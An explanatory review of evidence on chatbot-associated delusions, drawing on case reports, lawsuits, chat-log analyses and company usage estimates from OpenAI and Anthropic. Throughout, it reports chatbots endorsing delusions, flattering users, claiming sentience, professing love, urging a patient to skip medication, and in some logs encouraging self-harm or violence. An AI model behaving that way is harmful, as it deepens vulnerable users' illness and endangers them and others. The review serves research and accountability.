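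The messages show that the chatbot was supplying grandiose ideas before she reached hospital, and they may explain part of her insomnia. But she had a depressive episode about two months later and was diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which causes mania with or without a chatbot. The chatbot could have made the first episode start earlier or supplied its content, but the abstract has too little detail to tell whether it did either. Although the messages began about three months before she reached hospital and the obvious symptoms only a week before, the abstract doesn't give dates for the replies about supernatural powers, which may have come well before that last week or during it.

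*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. He avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages. Six weeks of the antipsychotic paliperidone had helped only a little. A peer-support worker who had gained his trust learned that he spent several hours a day talking to a chatbot he called Noah. The chatbot had agreed with him that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to skip doses.

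His doctors switched him to long-acting injections, so he no longer had to decide each day whether to take a pill. They talked with him about the harm Noah's advice had done and avoided arguing about whether Noah was right. He also agreed to delete his chat history, turn off the chatbot's memory and join a support group. His delusions weakened over about three months.

The chatbot didn't start this illness. If the account is right, the chatbot made the illness harder to treat, and doctors might have concluded that the drug didn't work when the patient wasn't taking it reliably. But Palaniyappan and Krishnadas don't say whether anyone read the conversations, and they acknowledge that patients also skip doses because they don't think they are ill. They call their account a "scenario" and a "vignette", so it is unclear how closely it follows one patient.

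In a fifth case, *Machine Madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes a 41-year-old man who worked long hours with AI, slept little and believed that unseen forces were targeting him because of that work. He was also using cannabis and anabolic steroids, which had been linked to psychosis in him before. The report calls this AI psychosis but includes nothing that an AI wrote to him. His delusions were about AI, but without the chat record nobody can tell whether a chatbot encouraged them, ignored them or told him to get help.

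### Accounts from users and families

Most early accounts came from journalists. In a typical example, CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* (2026) tells how Micky Small, a 54-year-old writer in Los Angeles, went to a beach in April 2025 for a sunset date with another writer, Aven, who never came. In *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2026, Morrin and other researchers reviewed press accounts. Shah and Morrin summarise those accounts as describing delusions and lost sleep without hallucinations, much like their own patient's symptoms.

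Pierre and colleagues doubt that everyone described in press reports was as healthy beforehand as reported, because mild mood disorders or stimulant use can go unnoticed without a careful clinical history.

The largest collection comes from the Human Line Project, a support group in Montreal for people harmed by chatbots. Its website had one form for affected people and another for those close to them. For *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) screened 237 responses sent between August 2025 and February 2026. They removed duplicates and responses with too little detail, which left 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand accounts. Pairs of clinicians recorded which symptoms, beliefs and consequences each account described.

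The clinicians found delusions in 102 of the 185 accounts. Of those 102, 57% involved grandiose beliefs and 34% persecutory ones. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious (46%), followed by religion, mystical ideas about technology, and scientific discoveries. The chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in about half of these 102 accounts. Across all 185, they found only three in which the chatbot had challenged the person's beliefs.

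Many of the consequences were serious. A third of all the accounts described a relationship breakdown, 21% a hospital admission and 17% a job loss. Four relatives or friends reported a death by suicide. About two-thirds of the accounts involved ChatGPT, but that may only be because so many people use it.

| What the account described | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
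| Belief that the AI is conscious | 16.8% | 45.6% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Social isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Chatbot validated the person's beliefs | 37.9% | 25.6% |
| First episode of a new mental illness | 31.6% | 58.9% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% |
| Hospital admission | 20.0% | 22.2% |

The two kinds of account differ so much that the combined figures can mislead. Among people who wrote about themselves, more than half had an earlier diagnosis of mental illness, though only 8.4% had been diagnosed with a psychotic disorder. The form for second-hand accounts had no question about earlier diagnoses, so the combined figure that Morrin and colleagues report, 32.4% with a previous mental illness, does not show that most people had none.

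Morrin and colleagues suggest that people who are deluded may not recognise it, and that relatives may report the more severe cases. The similar rates of hospital admission weigh slightly against the second explanation. The wording of the form may also have mattered, because it asked relatives directly about two of the items on which the accounts differ most: whether the person had said that the AI was conscious, alive or real, and whether they had isolated themselves. Relatives reported fewer cases of validation, perhaps because many hadn't seen the conversations.

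The clinicians had to judge all this from short, unverified descriptions. In 71% of accounts, they agreed on whether delusions were present. After adjusting for chance, they agreed less on whether the illness was new than on whether delusions were present. The form also had boxes for "delusions" and "psychosis" that relatives could tick.

Of the 86 people whose accounts gave a date, most said the harm began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that in April OpenAI released its overly flattering update to GPT-4o and expanded ChatGPT's memory of past chats. The update lasted only a few days, so it can't explain half a year of cases by itself. A simpler explanation may be that the form opened in August 2025 and people mostly reported recent harm.

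One of the paper's authors is the chief executive of the Human Line Project, and two others receive OpenAI funding for separate research. The Human Line Project exists because of these harms, so its involvement could bias the interpretation toward blaming chatbots, but researchers at King's College London did the coding without the group.

### Why more cases would not settle the question

A well-documented case can establish that something happens. For example, transcripts show that ChatGPT told a manic man that his brain was "finally unboxed" and discouraged him from taking an antipsychotic. Cases can also show the order of events and reveal problems that no one had thought to test for, such as a chatbot undermining someone's treatment.

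These reports can't show how often such harm happens, because doctors write up unusual patients and the people who fill in a harm form believe they were harmed. Someone whose chatbot persuaded them to see a doctor in time would probably appear in neither group. A case also can't show what would have happened to the person without the chatbot. Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists who reported the 26-year-old's case, has a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. The showers are a symptom of the mania, not a cause, and heavy chatbot use could be the same. López González, in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, reports that Sarma also thinks chatbots could trigger psychosis, or could make it start sooner or be more severe in people already prone to it.

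Coincidence alone would produce a great many cases. Morrin and colleagues cite a figure of 900 million people using ChatGPT each week. If they developed psychosis at NIMH's rates of 15 to 100 per 100,000 a year, and the chatbot had no effect on any of them, then

900,000,000 × (15 to 100) ÷ 100,000 = 135,000 to 900,000

of them would still develop psychosis in a year. The figure is rough, because the users differ from the general population in age and nationality. But many of these people would have talked to ChatGPT while they were becoming ill, and some would have become deluded about it. A few hundred accounts are therefore no evidence that psychosis has become more common. They are still worth collecting, because a chatbot that validates the delusions of someone who was going to fall ill anyway can do real damage.

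### The lawsuits

A lawsuit begins with one side's account. The person suing has to argue that the product caused the harm, so their lawyers have strong reason to stress how healthy their client was before. They have little reason to list other possible causes, which the case reports do list.

One of the first such suits, *Garcia v. Character AI*, alleged that a chatbot had encouraged self-harm and that the company was responsible for a death. According to the University of Florida's *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI*, a federal court in Florida let the negligence and failure-to-warn claims proceed in 2025 and was cautious about treating a chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. The court considered whether the claims would be valid if the allegations were true, but didn't decide whether they were true. The parties later agreed to settle.

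The largest group of cases is against OpenAI. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports that two legal organisations filed seven suits on 6 November 2025, alleging that the company released GPT-4o despite internal warnings about its sycophancy. The lawyers then asked for a single judge to handle these suits and an earlier one.

That request and the court's response appear in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The lawyers allege that ChatGPT's memory, human-like manner, flattery and constant availability made users psychologically dependent on it, and state that chatbots can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, warns that the request is partisan. It notes that five of the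 eight cases concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Four allege that the company broke California's law against encouraging suicide, which is a different claim from causing delusions, although one person's case may involve both.

On 3 February 2026 the court granted the request, which OpenAI had supported and two of the plaintiffs had opposed. It also added four more suits, bringing the total to 12. The court found the cases complex and suitable for coordination, but made no finding about whether ChatGPT harmed anyone.

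Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a later suit by a man with bipolar disorder, who alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions he had shared with it and encouraged him to attempt suicide. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law, one of the two organisations behind the 2025 suits, announced three more. One concerns a 15-year-old boy who died by suicide. The other two are on behalf of Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who say that months of conversations with ChatGPT gave them psychosis and that they are now recovering. Much like the 26-year-old in the case report, Hill had wanted to communicate with someone close to her who had died, but so far only her lawyers, and no independent clinician, have publicly described her case.

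Other companies face similar claims. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) describes a suit filed in November on behalf of a 13-year-old girl. The suit alleges that Gemini told her she had several severe psychological disorders and helped her hide her distress from her family. It relies partly on a California law on companion chatbots that took effect this year.

OpenAI has already made part of its likely defence against lawsuits over delusions in a Florida case that doesn't involve them. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a man plan the mass shooting in which he killed her husband. The company replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument may be harder to make about a user who described his delusions to the chatbot at length. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech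 Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the two sides also dispute whether the First Amendment protects the company, a question the *Garcia* ruling left largely open.

### The attorneys general

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general of US states and territories wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) says the coalition asked for safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings, and wanted the companies to commit to changes by 16 January 2026. The letter cites several deaths, including two teenagers' suicides and a murder-suicide in Connecticut.

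Inside Investigator's *Tong, 41 Other AGs Turn to AI Execs* quotes the attorneys general's letter, which complains about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Psychiatrists use "delusional" to describe a person's beliefs, but the letter applies it to a chatbot's text, so it doesn't distinguish between a chatbot that states something false and one whose user loses touch with reality. The law firm Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025) explains the letter's legal theory that such outputs may be "dark patterns", designs that manipulate consumers, and so may already break state law. Courts don't have to accept that theory, but attorneys general can investigate and sue companies, so their letter has more force than a complaint from a campaign group.

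The coordinated suits may eventually produce better evidence than the letter or the complaints. The plaintiffs' lawyers expect to obtain terabytes of data from OpenAI and to question expert witnesses. If they do, both sides could examine complete conversations alongside medical records for the same people, which hardly any published cases allow. But a jury would decide whether the product probably contributed to one person's injury, and a verdict for that person would not show how many other users are at risk.

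## Evidence from real conversations and company usage data

Case reports and lawsuits each concern one person, and few include complete conversations. Researchers have since obtained chat logs from 19 people who say a chatbot harmed them, and OpenAI and Anthropic have searched their own users' conversations for signs of delusion. The company figures cover millions of people but, unlike the logs, reveal very little about any of them.

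### Nineteen people's chat logs

Moore and colleagues obtained 391,562 messages from 19 participants for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. Some participants answered an online survey between September 2025 and January 2026, and others donated logs through the Human Line Project. The model was GPT-4o in 81% of the cases where the researchers knew which one was used. About half the participants discussed the chatbot's supposed sentience, about half developed pseudoscientific theories, and one died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

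The researchers couldn't read every message closely, so they used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to label them. They wrote 28 codes, or labels, for things a user or chatbot might do, such as claiming that the chatbot is sentient. Gemini read each message along with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted, from 0 to 10. Most codes needed a score of at least 7 to count, and those about harm needed at least 9.

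To check these labels, the researchers drew 20 messages for each code, half at random and half from those Gemini had labelled. Three people judged each message without seeing Gemini's answer.

| Code | Average share of messages | Gemini's labels that people upheld |
|---|---|---|
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% of user messages | 8 of 12 |
| User treats the chatbot as a person | 18.7% of user messages | 10 of 13 |
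| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% of chatbot messages | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot misrepresents what it can do | 36.7% of chatbot messages | 5 of 14 |
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65.0% of chatbot messages | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot says the user or the chat has grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages | 4 of 13 |

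The shares are averages of each participant's own rate. Two of the 19 participants account for 48% of all the messages, so a simple count would largely reflect their conversations.

Moore and colleagues write in one place that more than 80% of chatbot messages contained a marker of sycophancy, and in another that more than 70% did. Both figures include a lot of ordinary behaviour, because one of the six markers is restating what the user has just said, as a good listener does.

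### How far to trust the labels

Gemini agreed with the majority of the human judges on 77.9% of the 560 messages. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Given how often each side applied the labels, they would have agreed on about 48.9% of messages by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.779 − 0.489) ÷ (1 − 0.489), or about 0.57 (0.566 exactly). The human judges scored 0.613 among themselves on a similar measure, so Gemini did nearly as well as people on a task where people often disagree.

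That result is less reassuring about the rates, because half the sample was messages that Gemini had already labelled, which made labels far more common in it than in the logs. Among the 280 messages drawn at random, Gemini applied 49 labels, and people agreed with only 19 of them (39%). People would have applied 25 labels in total, about half as many as Gemini did. The rates for the vaguer codes are probably the most inflated, while the rate for claims of sentience looks fairly reliable. But none of these checks is precise, because each code was checked on only 20 messages.

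The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem than the labelling errors. Everyone in the study had reported harm, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. They didn't label the logs of people who chat just as much and stay well. Praise in 65% of a chatbot's replies can't explain much of the difference between the two groups if healthy heavy users get it in, say, 60% of replies. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their codes describe these participants and can't be used to identify a delusional log. Several of the logs span more than two years, so comparing someone's earlier messages with their later ones could partly make up for the missing comparison group.

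### Replies to people in crisis

The researchers read every user message that Gemini had labelled as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. Within three messages after a suicidal one, the chatbot acknowledged the person's feelings in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm in 56.4%. It encouraged or helped with self-harm in 9.9%.

When users sent violent messages, the chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. Elsewhere the paper gives 17% as the rate of encouragement, which looks like a mix-up with the rate of discouragement.

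These percentages are less reliable than they look. The researchers hand-checked all the labelled user messages but only a sample of the labelled replies. In that sample, they upheld three of Gemini's ten labels for encouraging violence and three of ten for encouraging self-harm. The messages also came from very few people, and only two participants wrote five or more violent ones. But a chatbot did encourage violence at least once. One man wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he thought it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then, if he still wanted to, take revenge.

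### Romance, sentience and longer conversations

Conversations went on for longer after messages about love. To measure this, Moore and colleagues fitted an equation for each code:

log(messages remaining) = a + b × (1 if the message has the label, otherwise 0) + c × (share of the conversation already over)

The last term is needed because more of the conversation remains after an early message. Raising e to the power b gives the ratio of the remaining lengths. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long as after other messages at the same point. The researchers seem to mean that it was more than 50% longer after a claim of sentience.

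A chatbot that professes love may keep people talking, but romance and long conversations could also have a shared cause. People who are already attached to a chatbot may both talk to it for longer and bring up love more often. Loneliness or trouble sleeping might also make a late-night conversation both longer and more romantic.

Differences between participants could also produce the pattern. The chatbots expressed romantic interest in 9.1% of messages for the average participant but in about 22% of all chatbot messages, so they expressed it much more often to the heaviest users. Because the equation compares messages across all the logs, not only within one person's conversations, a few people who wrote a great deal and were in love with their chatbots could account for much of the link.

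Similar doubts apply to what happens from one message to the next. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as average to express it within three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. That average covers all the logs, including conversations about work or physics, so these figures don't show whether the chatbot was responding to the user's declaration or the two were already in a romantic conversation that either could have started.

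### Separating the user's influence from the chatbot's

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used the order of messages in the same 19 people's logs to study who influenced whom. They labeled each message as endorsing a delusion or not, then estimated how much each delusional message raised the odds of another one later. They did this for four pathways: user to chatbot, chatbot to user, user to their own later messages, and chatbot to its own later messages.

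For each message, their model works roughly like this:

log-odds of a delusional message = the speaker's usual level + influence of the other party's earlier messages + influence of the speaker's own earlier messages

Each delusional message adds to the influence along a pathway, and that addition then fades:

influence left after n turns = starting strength × 0.5^(n ÷ half-life)

The half-life is the number of turns it takes for half the influence to disappear. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The two middle columns below show the results of applying the second formula to the published estimates.

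| Pathway | Starting strength | Half-life, in turns | Left after one turn | Left after three turns | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.26 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 1.09 |

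A delusional message from the user strongly affects the chatbot's next reply but has almost no effect three replies later. The chatbot's effect on the user starts out weaker but fades more slowly. Over a whole conversation, the effect of the chatbot's earlier replies on its later ones is by far the largest. On average, it roughly triples the odds that a reply endorses a delusion.

Each delusional message from a chatbot has only a slightly stronger and longer-lasting effect on the chatbot's own later messages than a user's has on the user's. Most of the difference in the last column arises because the chatbots endorsed delusions nearly twice as often (in 28.6% of their messages, compared with 15.3% of the users'). Their delusional replies are so frequent that each new one arrives before the effect of the last has faded, so the influence builds up.

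A chatbot may repeat its own earlier claims because the text it continues includes its previous replies. If it has called the user a prophet for 50 messages, it is likely to keep doing so. GPT-5.4 gave worse replies after longer histories in *DelusionEval*, which lends this explanation some experimental support. Mehta and colleagues conclude that safety tests should check whether a chatbot can recover after a bad reply, as well as whether it avoids giving one.

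They also tested whether their statistical model needed to include the chatbot's influence on the user. Without it, the model fitted the data much worse (chi-squared = 2,988 with 3 degrees of freedom, far beyond what chance would produce). So a chatbot's delusional messages help to predict the user's next ones, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages.

Statisticians call this Granger causality, but it measures prediction and doesn't prove cause. If two people message each other about telepathy for an hour, what each one writes predicts what the other writes next, whether or not either is changing the other's mind. A lasting topic would also make the chatbot's replies resemble its earlier ones, which would exaggerate the estimate of its influence on itself. The labelling may add to the problem, because Gemini was given the three previous messages with each one it labelled.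 A delusional reply from the chatbot may have made Gemini more likely to label the user's answer delusional.

A delusional message also doesn't show how firmly the person who wrote it believed it, and the study didn't measure what happened when chatbots disagreed. The result fits the idea of a delusional spiral and weakens the argument that chatbots only echo their users, but it comes from 19 people whose conversations had all gone wrong.

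### OpenAI's estimate of users in crisis

The most widely quoted company figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Irina Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics program at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, considers this estimate alongside the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had recently reported. With that many users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people a week.

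To make the estimate, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like. Outside clinicians reviewed the guides, and OpenAI then used a detection system to look for such conversations among real ones. The company called the result an initial analysis that might change significantly as its methods improved, and warned that later figures might not be comparable.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer estimate than the one from October 2025. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) describes new tests using long simulated conversations but has no new figure for psychosis or mania. There is probably no earlier estimate either. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that before the trouble with GPT-4o, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud and foreign influence operations and did not yet search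 conversations for psychological distress. A single estimate can't show whether the problem grew while GPT-4o was at its most flattering or shrank afterwards.

OpenAI based its estimate of 560,000 people on signs of psychosis or mania in what users wrote, whatever the chatbot replied, so it isn't a count of AI psychosis cases. Some of these people will have been ill for years, and some may have got sensible advice from the chatbot. The estimate also can't be compared with NIMH's yearly rate of new psychosis cases, because it includes mania and long-standing illness and covers a single week.

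### Why a sign in a message is not a diagnosis

Someone who types "They are putting thoughts in my head" could be a person with schizophrenia, a novelist trying out dialogue, a nursing student revising for an exam, or a teenager complaining about advertisements. A detection system has only the text, whereas a psychiatrist would ask how long the person had felt this way, how sure they were, whether they were taking drugs, and whether they were still sleeping and going to work.

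It will also miss people like someone who believes he has solved physics, who may ask only for help with equations and a letter to a space agency. OpenAI says in a later post that warning signs can be subtle and spread across many messages. The post describes a system that carries safety notes from one part of a conversation to another, but this system covers self-harm and harm to others, not delusions.

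Even a very accurate system has trouble identifying people with a rare condition, because a small error rate among the many healthy people produces many false alarms. Suppose one user in 10,000 is psychotic, and a system catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would correctly flag 90 people and wrongly flag about 10,000, so fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged would be psychotic.

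OpenAI's system must raise far fewer false alarms than that, or it would have flagged many more than 0.07% of users. But a tiny error rate is enough to change the answer:

share flagged = (true share × share of true cases caught) + (everyone else × false alarm rate)

OpenAI hasn't said how often its system makes either kind of mistake, or whether it corrected the estimate for them. If it didn't, and the system catches 80% of true cases, then 0.07% could mean any of the following:

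| Healthy users wrongly flagged | True share of users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0875% | 700,000 |
| 3 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 400,000 |
| 5 in 10,000 | 0.025% | 200,000 |
| 7 in 10,000 | 0% | 0 |

If the system catches only 40% of true cases, the first three figures double. So the published estimate is consistent with anything from almost nobody to well over a million people, though neither extreme is likely.

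People who send more messages are more likely to be flagged by mistake. If one flagged message is enough to count a person, and the system wrongly flags one message in 100,000, then about 0.1% of healthy people who send 100 messages a week would be counted. That is more than the 0.07% OpenAI reported for all users.

OpenAI explains the same difficulty in a footnote and says it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. Having people read the flagged messages would help, but there are a great many of them, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of staff who can't keep up.

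### Anthropic's study of Claude

Unlike OpenAI, which looked for signs of illness in users, Anthropic looked for conversations that might mislead them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 to study "disempowerment". They use the term for conversations that leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not really their own, or acting against their own values.

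A small Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of disempowerment. It found a severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300.

"Severe" covers both confirming delusional beliefs and supplying made-up information, so an invented court case could count. However, the researchers found that outright fabrication was rare and that flattering agreement was the most common problem. In some groups of conversations, Claude told users that they were being stalked or that they were prophets, using words such as "CONFIRMED". Users typically asked for validation, got it and built on it, and most of these conversations grew more extreme. This matches the pattern Østergaard proposed, though this study, too, was only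 observational.

Most conversations with distorted content probably did not involve anything close to psychosis. Sharma and colleagues found that the most common subject in moderate and severe cases combined was what someone else was thinking or feeling. A chatbot that assures a woman that her ex-boyfriend is a narcissist may be misleading her, but believing it would not make her delusional.

In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, such as thanking Claude for opening their eyes or ending a relationship over the belief. They looked for these signs in moderate cases as well, so the 0.048% is not a share of the 0.076%. The figure probably misses many people who acted on a false belief only after closing the app, since the conversation wouldn't show it.

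Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and to those where they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Cheng and colleagues found a similar preference for flattery in their experiments.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, problems of this kind became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They rose sharply around June 2025, roughly when Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were released. But the overall rise was gradual, and the people who leave ratings may have changed. For instance, if models made fewer simple mistakes, fewer users would leave ratings to complain about them, and personal conversations would make up a larger share of the set.

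The headline rates from the logs and the two companies measure different things:

| Source | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* | User messages that endorse a delusion, among 19 people who reported harm | 15.5% |
| OpenAI | Weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Messages with such signs | 0.01% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations in which Claude could severely distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% |
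| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations in which the user seems to have adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |

The 0.07% and 0.076% figures are close by coincidence. The first is a share of people and the second is a share of conversations, and a person may have dozens of conversations in a week. The gap between 15.5% and 0.01% exists mostly because Moore and colleagues kept only logs that contained delusions.

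### What outside researchers cannot check

Outsiders can check some of what the companies report about their models. OpenAI said in the October post that an update to GPT-5 had cut unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65% compared with the version released on 15 August. Kirgis and colleagues likewise found that GPT-5 behaved much better in October than an earlier project had found in August.

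Outside researchers can't check OpenAI's 0.07% figure in the same way, because OpenAI hasn't released its detection system, the number of conversations it searched, or any of those conversations. The clinicians it consulted agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, and OpenAI didn't report how often they agreed that a user showed signs of psychosis.

Anthropic has been more open. Sharma and colleagues published their instructions to the rating models, so another company or research group could repeat the analysis on its own logs, although nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the ratings on the original conversations. The paper also reports that more than 95% of Claude's ratings came within one level of a human's. That is a generous standard on a four-level scale, because it counts as agreement when Claude rates a conversation severe and a person rates it moderate,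 and the 0.076% figure depends on that distinction.

Much of this secrecy is justified because people tell chatbots things they would not tell anyone else. Moore and colleagues also withheld their participants' logs, releasing only their codes and software. They suggest that companies give independent researchers anonymised records of suspected harm, including borderline cases. Clinicians could then read a random sample of flagged and unflagged conversations to estimate how often the detection systems are wrong. To learn whether the users were ill, they would also need the users' consent and medical records, because a chat log seldom shows whether someone later saw a doctor or had been ill for years before using ChatGPT.

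## Medical records and surveys on how common the problem is

OpenAI and Anthropic could search millions of conversations but couldn't tell which users were ill. Researchers who work from medical records know who was ill because a doctor diagnosed them, but they learn about a patient's chatbot use only if somebody wrote it down.

### The Vanderbilt study

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee noticed more patients arriving with delusions that involved AI, and counted them in the centre's records. Zachary Bergson, Julia Sheffield and colleagues published the results in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), the team classed 28 (0.013%) of the 215,712 people who received mental health care at the centre between 1 December 2022 and 15 April 2026 as having AI psychosis.

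According to the team's preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, they arrived at the 28 by searching the records for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", then discarding records unrelated to AI and those of patients whose main diagnosis did not include psychosis. Лищук (2026), in *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые*, a report on the Russian science site N + 1, says this cut more than 578,000 hospital and clinic encounters to 187, involving 73 patients. Their median age was 32, and about two-thirds were men.

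Three raters read the notes and sorted the 73 patients into three groups. They counted a patient as having AI psychosis if using a chatbot had made the symptoms worse. The other two groups served as comparisons.

| Group | Patients | In their first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| AI psychosis | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Neutral chatbot use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |
| Delusions about AI, with no record of chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |

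For each patient with AI psychosis, the raters also chose one of the four roles a chatbot can have. They chose amplifier for 18 patients (64%), object for six (21%), catalyst for three (11%) and co-author for one (4%).

A first episode often builds up for weeks or months before the person sees a psychiatrist, so a chatbot can amplify symptoms that no one has treated yet. This would help explain why 17 of the 28 patients were in a first episode, although the raters classed the chatbot as a catalyst, meaning that it set off the illness, in only three cases. They must have given it some other role in at least 14 of the 17 first episodes. At least seven of the 18 amplifier cases were also first episodes, since only 11 patients were not in one.

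The raters therefore seem to have used "amplifier" more broadly than Torous, who helped devise the four roles. In the Harvard Gazette, he reserves the term for patients with "a documented history of psychosis or delusions". Under his definition, some of the Vanderbilt amplifier cases would need another label, possibly "catalyst". The right label depends on whether patients' strange ideas began before they used the chatbot, which may not be clear from a doctor's note written weeks later.

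### Why first episodes stand out

Sheffield's explanation is that people in the early stages of psychosis are confused by what is happening to them and "hungry for answers", so they turn to a chatbot that will give them some. The 26-year-old who asked ChatGPT about her dead brother fits this description. A patient having their fifth episode may already have heard an explanation from their doctors, whether or not they accept it.

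Age could account for part of the pattern. The patients with AI psychosis were significantly younger than the others. Psychosis usually begins early in adulthood, so a younger group would include more first episodes even if chatbots had no effect. The patients with AI psychosis were also more likely to have a diagnosis of unspecified psychosis, which doctors often give when it is too early to tell how an illness will develop.

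Another possible explanation is that doctors ask more about a patient's recent life when they first meet the patient. If so, the notes should also record harmless chatbot use mainly in first episodes, but only three of the 17 neutral users were in a first episode. This is some evidence against the explanation, though doctors may be more likely to record that a patient spent a night talking to ChatGPT than that the patient asked it for a recipe.

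Patients in a first episode may still have had earlier psychiatric problems. Лищук reports that patients with AI psychosis did not differ significantly from the other groups in past psychiatric admissions, prescriptions for psychiatric drugs or suicide attempts, but the groups were so small that the study could have missed a fairly large difference. The 61% figure is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 42% to 76%.

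### How many patients the notes might have missed

The 0.013% figure is low partly because the 215,712 patients include everyone who received mental health care, and most people who seek help for depression or anxiety will never have psychosis. If 5% of the patients had a psychotic illness (an invented figure, for illustration), the 28 would be 0.26% of that group.

The count is also probably too low, because the search could find only what staff had recorded. Across all the records, only 45 patients with psychosis had any documented chatbot use, harmful or neutral. Suppose, cautiously, that 2,000 of the centre's patients had psychosis and that a quarter of them used chatbots at some point in those three years. That would make 500 chatbot users, and staff would have recorded chatbot use for fewer than one in ten of them.

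Staff are much more likely to note that a patient believes ChatGPT has chosen him as a prophet than that he uses it for cooking, so the number of AI psychosis cases isn't necessarily ten times too low. If they recorded half of the harmful cases, the true figure would be 0.026%, and if they recorded one in ten, it would be 0.13%. The study doesn't show which is closer.

Some cases in the records may be in the wrong group. If a patient believes that ChatGPT is spying on him and his doctor didn't ask whether he uses it, he would be counted as having delusions about AI without chatbot use. Moving all 28 patients in that group to the AI psychosis group would double the number of AI psychosis cases, though they probably don't all belong there.

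The count of 28 could also be too high. The raters worked from doctors' notes and used a rating system that nobody has clinically validated. Heavy chatbot use can be a symptom, like the showers that Sarma's patient takes when becoming manic. A rater who mistook that symptom for a cause would wrongly add a patient to the 28.

Sheffield wants psychiatrists to ask patients how much they use AI and how they use it, and to keep asking, because heavy use may isolate people. Routine questions would also give researchers a much better count of cases, but the number of recorded cases would rise sharply even if nothing else had changed.

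### Did GPT-4o make a difference?

Psychiatric News reports that 24 of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and that the researchers linked this timing to the model's known sycophancy.

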